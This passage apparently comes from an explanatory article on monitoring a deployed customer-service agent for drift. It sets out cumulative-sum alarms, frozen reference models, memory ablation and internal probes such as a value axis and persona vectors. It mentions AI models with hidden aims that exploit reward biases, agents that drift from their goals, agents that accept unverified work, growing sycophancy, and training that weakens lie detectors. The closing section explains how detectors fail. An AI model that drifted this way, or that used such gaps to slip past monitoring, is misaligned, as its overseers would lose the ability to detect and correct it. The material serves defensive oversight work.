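Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features. One feature became active when the model mentioned a country's population for no reason, recommended films or exploited several other biases. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to technical text, including chemistry terms. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether it would have helped an auditor find the hidden aim.

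Asking a model about its goals can reveal drift when nobody has trained it to hide them. At the end of a stock-trading simulation, Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goals, and the answers generally matched what the agents had done. Some agents that had drifted described a mixture of the old and new goals.

### Watching a rate over time

Audits take effort, so the shop also needs a daily measure that takes less work. Suppose it has 1,000 chats a day, and a fixed classifier counts those in which the agent apologizes although nothing has gone wrong. The normal rate is 2%, or 20 chats, but chance alone will often move the count to 16 or 24, so a single high day means little. A cumulative sum, which quality-control engineers have used since the 1950s, can detect a small but lasting rise.

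If x is today's rate in percent, the sum changes each day by

S ← max(0, S + x − 2 − 0.5).

The 2 is the baseline, and the 0.5 is an allowance that keeps small excesses from adding up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a run of good days doesn't hide a later problem. The shop investigates when S reaches 2.2.

Without chance variation, a jump to 3% adds 0.5 to the sum each day. The sum rises from 2.0 on day 4 to 2.5 on day 5, which triggers the alarm. If the rate instead rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, the sum stays at zero for 50 days, until the rate passes 2.5%. The sum then grows by 0.01 on day 51, 0.02 on day 52 and so on. It rises from 2.10 on day 70 to 2.31 on day 71, which triggers the alarm when the rate is only 2.71%.

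If the underlying rate stayed at 2% and the chats were independent, this alarm would go off by chance less than once a century on average. Real chats aren't independent because a gift-card promotion can bring in hundreds of similar questions in one day, so the shop should expect more frequent false alarms.

Updating the baseline every week to keep up with changes in the business can let a slow rise escape detection completely. If the rate rises by 0.01 points a day, it is never more than 0.1 points above the previous week's average, which is well within the allowance. The sum stays at zero even after a year, when the rate has reached 5.65%.

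Updating the baseline weekly can also miss a sudden jump. If the rate jumps to 3% on the fourth day of a week, the sum reaches 2.0 by the end of that week. The new baseline is then 2.57%, the average of three normal days and four high ones. A rate of 3% now exceeds the baseline by less than the allowance, so the sum begins to fall and the alarm never goes off. The shop should therefore keep the baseline from release and change it only after someone has explained the difference.

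### Comparing the agent with copies of itself

An alarm could still be due only to a change in what customers are asking. To check, developers can run the same chats through a frozen reference model, which is the copy saved in release week with its original weights and memory. If the current agent's rate is 2.71% and the reference model's is 2%, the agent has changed.

Both versions have to answer the same customer message after the same earlier conversation, because if each carried on its own chat, the customers would soon be replying to different things. The shop could also apply the cumulative sum to the daily difference between the versions, which would remove most of the variation from the customers.

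Removing the memory shows how much of a change comes from stored notes. The shop can combine old and new weights with an empty and a current memory, as in this invented example:

| | Empty memory | Current memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at release | 2% | 4% |
| Current weights | 3% | 6% |

Here the memory raises the rate by 2 points with the old weights and by 3 with the new ones, so the memory and the new weights each increase the other's effect. The method works only if the memory is completely empty. When Cahyono deleted only one part of the agents' memory, such as their private reflections, the agents kept accepting unverified work in eight of nine cases.

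If the weights have changed, the shop can also test whether the ratings caused it. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) used a yoked twin, a second copy of a model that receives the same rewards as the first copy regardless of its own answers. Experience of controlling their rewards changed how the models learned later tasks. The shop could similarly update one copy on its real ratings and a twin on the same ratings attached to the wrong chats. If unneeded apologies increased only in the copy updated on the real ratings, the link between apologies and ratings would be the likely cause.

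### Measures inside the model

Value transfer is a change in the agent's own value estimates, so reading those estimates directly would help detect it. Most language models have no separate part that computes learned value, but their internal activity may contain something similar.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of the small model Qwen3-8B, which they call the value axis. They wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to fit a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. To find the axis, they took the model's average activity just after the player had met the rule and subtracted its average activity just before that point. On 25 new rules, the model's activity along this axis was higher for a word after success than for one before success in more than 95% of comparisons.

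They then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit," over others in a list. The preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of trials before training, about what chance would produce, and in 36.2% afterward. When the words appeared in ordinary sentences, the reading for the preferred word rose about 25 times as much as the reading for words the training hadn't favored.

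This is the most direct evidence that training can attach something like value to an arbitrary feature. But even after training aimed at one word, another word had the highest reading in almost two-thirds of trials. Jiang and colleagues also think the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable a word is. Raising the reading for an option in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often. They did most of their work on one small model.

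A related measure depends on how the model learned of an outcome. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models move through a maze in which a wind carried them to a good or a bad tile. In some runs, a message announced in advance which tile it would be. The researchers found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones after an announcement. In runs without an announcement, the direction kept only 24% to 55% of its advantage over guessing, even though the models had received the same score. An agent's reading for apologies could therefore change because its memory or the earlier conversation had changed, even if it valued apologies as much as before.

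Removing this direction from the basic model hardly changed how the announcements influenced its moves. After reinforcement learning on the maze, removing the direction reduced the announcements' influence by about 19%. The direction also predicted future reward much better than before. Such measures may therefore be more informative after a model has learned from reward.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar subtraction to find directions for character traits such as sycophancy. A model's shift along these directions during training correlated with how strongly it later showed the trait, and measurements taken during use could help predict how strongly its next reply would show it. With these measurements, the shop could tell that its agent was becoming more flattering in general, but not that it valued apologies.

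Neither method alone can show that value has moved to a particular feature. The value axis comes closer, because the shop could compare readings for apologies at release and later, using the same conversations both times and neutral phrases as controls. A rise would still be ambiguous, since even a correct forecast can give apologies a high value. The shop would also need to see that the reading stays high when no solution follows and that the agent gives up reward to apologize.

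### What makes detectors fail

A detector becomes less reliable once developers train against it, as in the toy model by Clymer and colleagues. They cite work by Cundy and colleagues in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective, though it is unclear whether longer training would make them useless. Developers should therefore keep some test chats and internal readings out of training and use them only to check whether a repair has worked.

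Most of these methods also require someone to name the feature first. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because an employee happened to notice a few. Reading an agent's explanations might suggest other features, but recent models show less of their reasoning.

The table shows what each method would find if each of the five kinds of drift had caused the extra apologies.

| Method | Signal change | Value transfer | Habit | Memory-driven shift | Late-revealed error |
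|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that apologies lower satisfaction | Apologies stop if the agent was pursuing ratings | Apologies continue, even without a trigger | Apologies continue when something triggers them | Unclear without a memory-free run | Unclear without the same test at release |
| Paired replies, rescored with each reward model | Apologies gain points | No change | No change | No change | No change |
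| Cumulative sum | Alarm, cause unknown | Alarm, cause unknown | Alarm, cause unknown | Alarm, cause unknown | Alarm, cause unknown |
| Frozen reference model on the same chats | Versions differ | Versions differ | Versions differ | Versions differ | Versions behave alike |
| Current weights with an empty memory | Apologies continue | Apologies continue | Apologies continue | Old behavior returns | Apologies continue |
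| Value axis, compared with release | Ambiguous | Reading for apologies may rise | Probably no change | Ambiguous | No change on the same chats |
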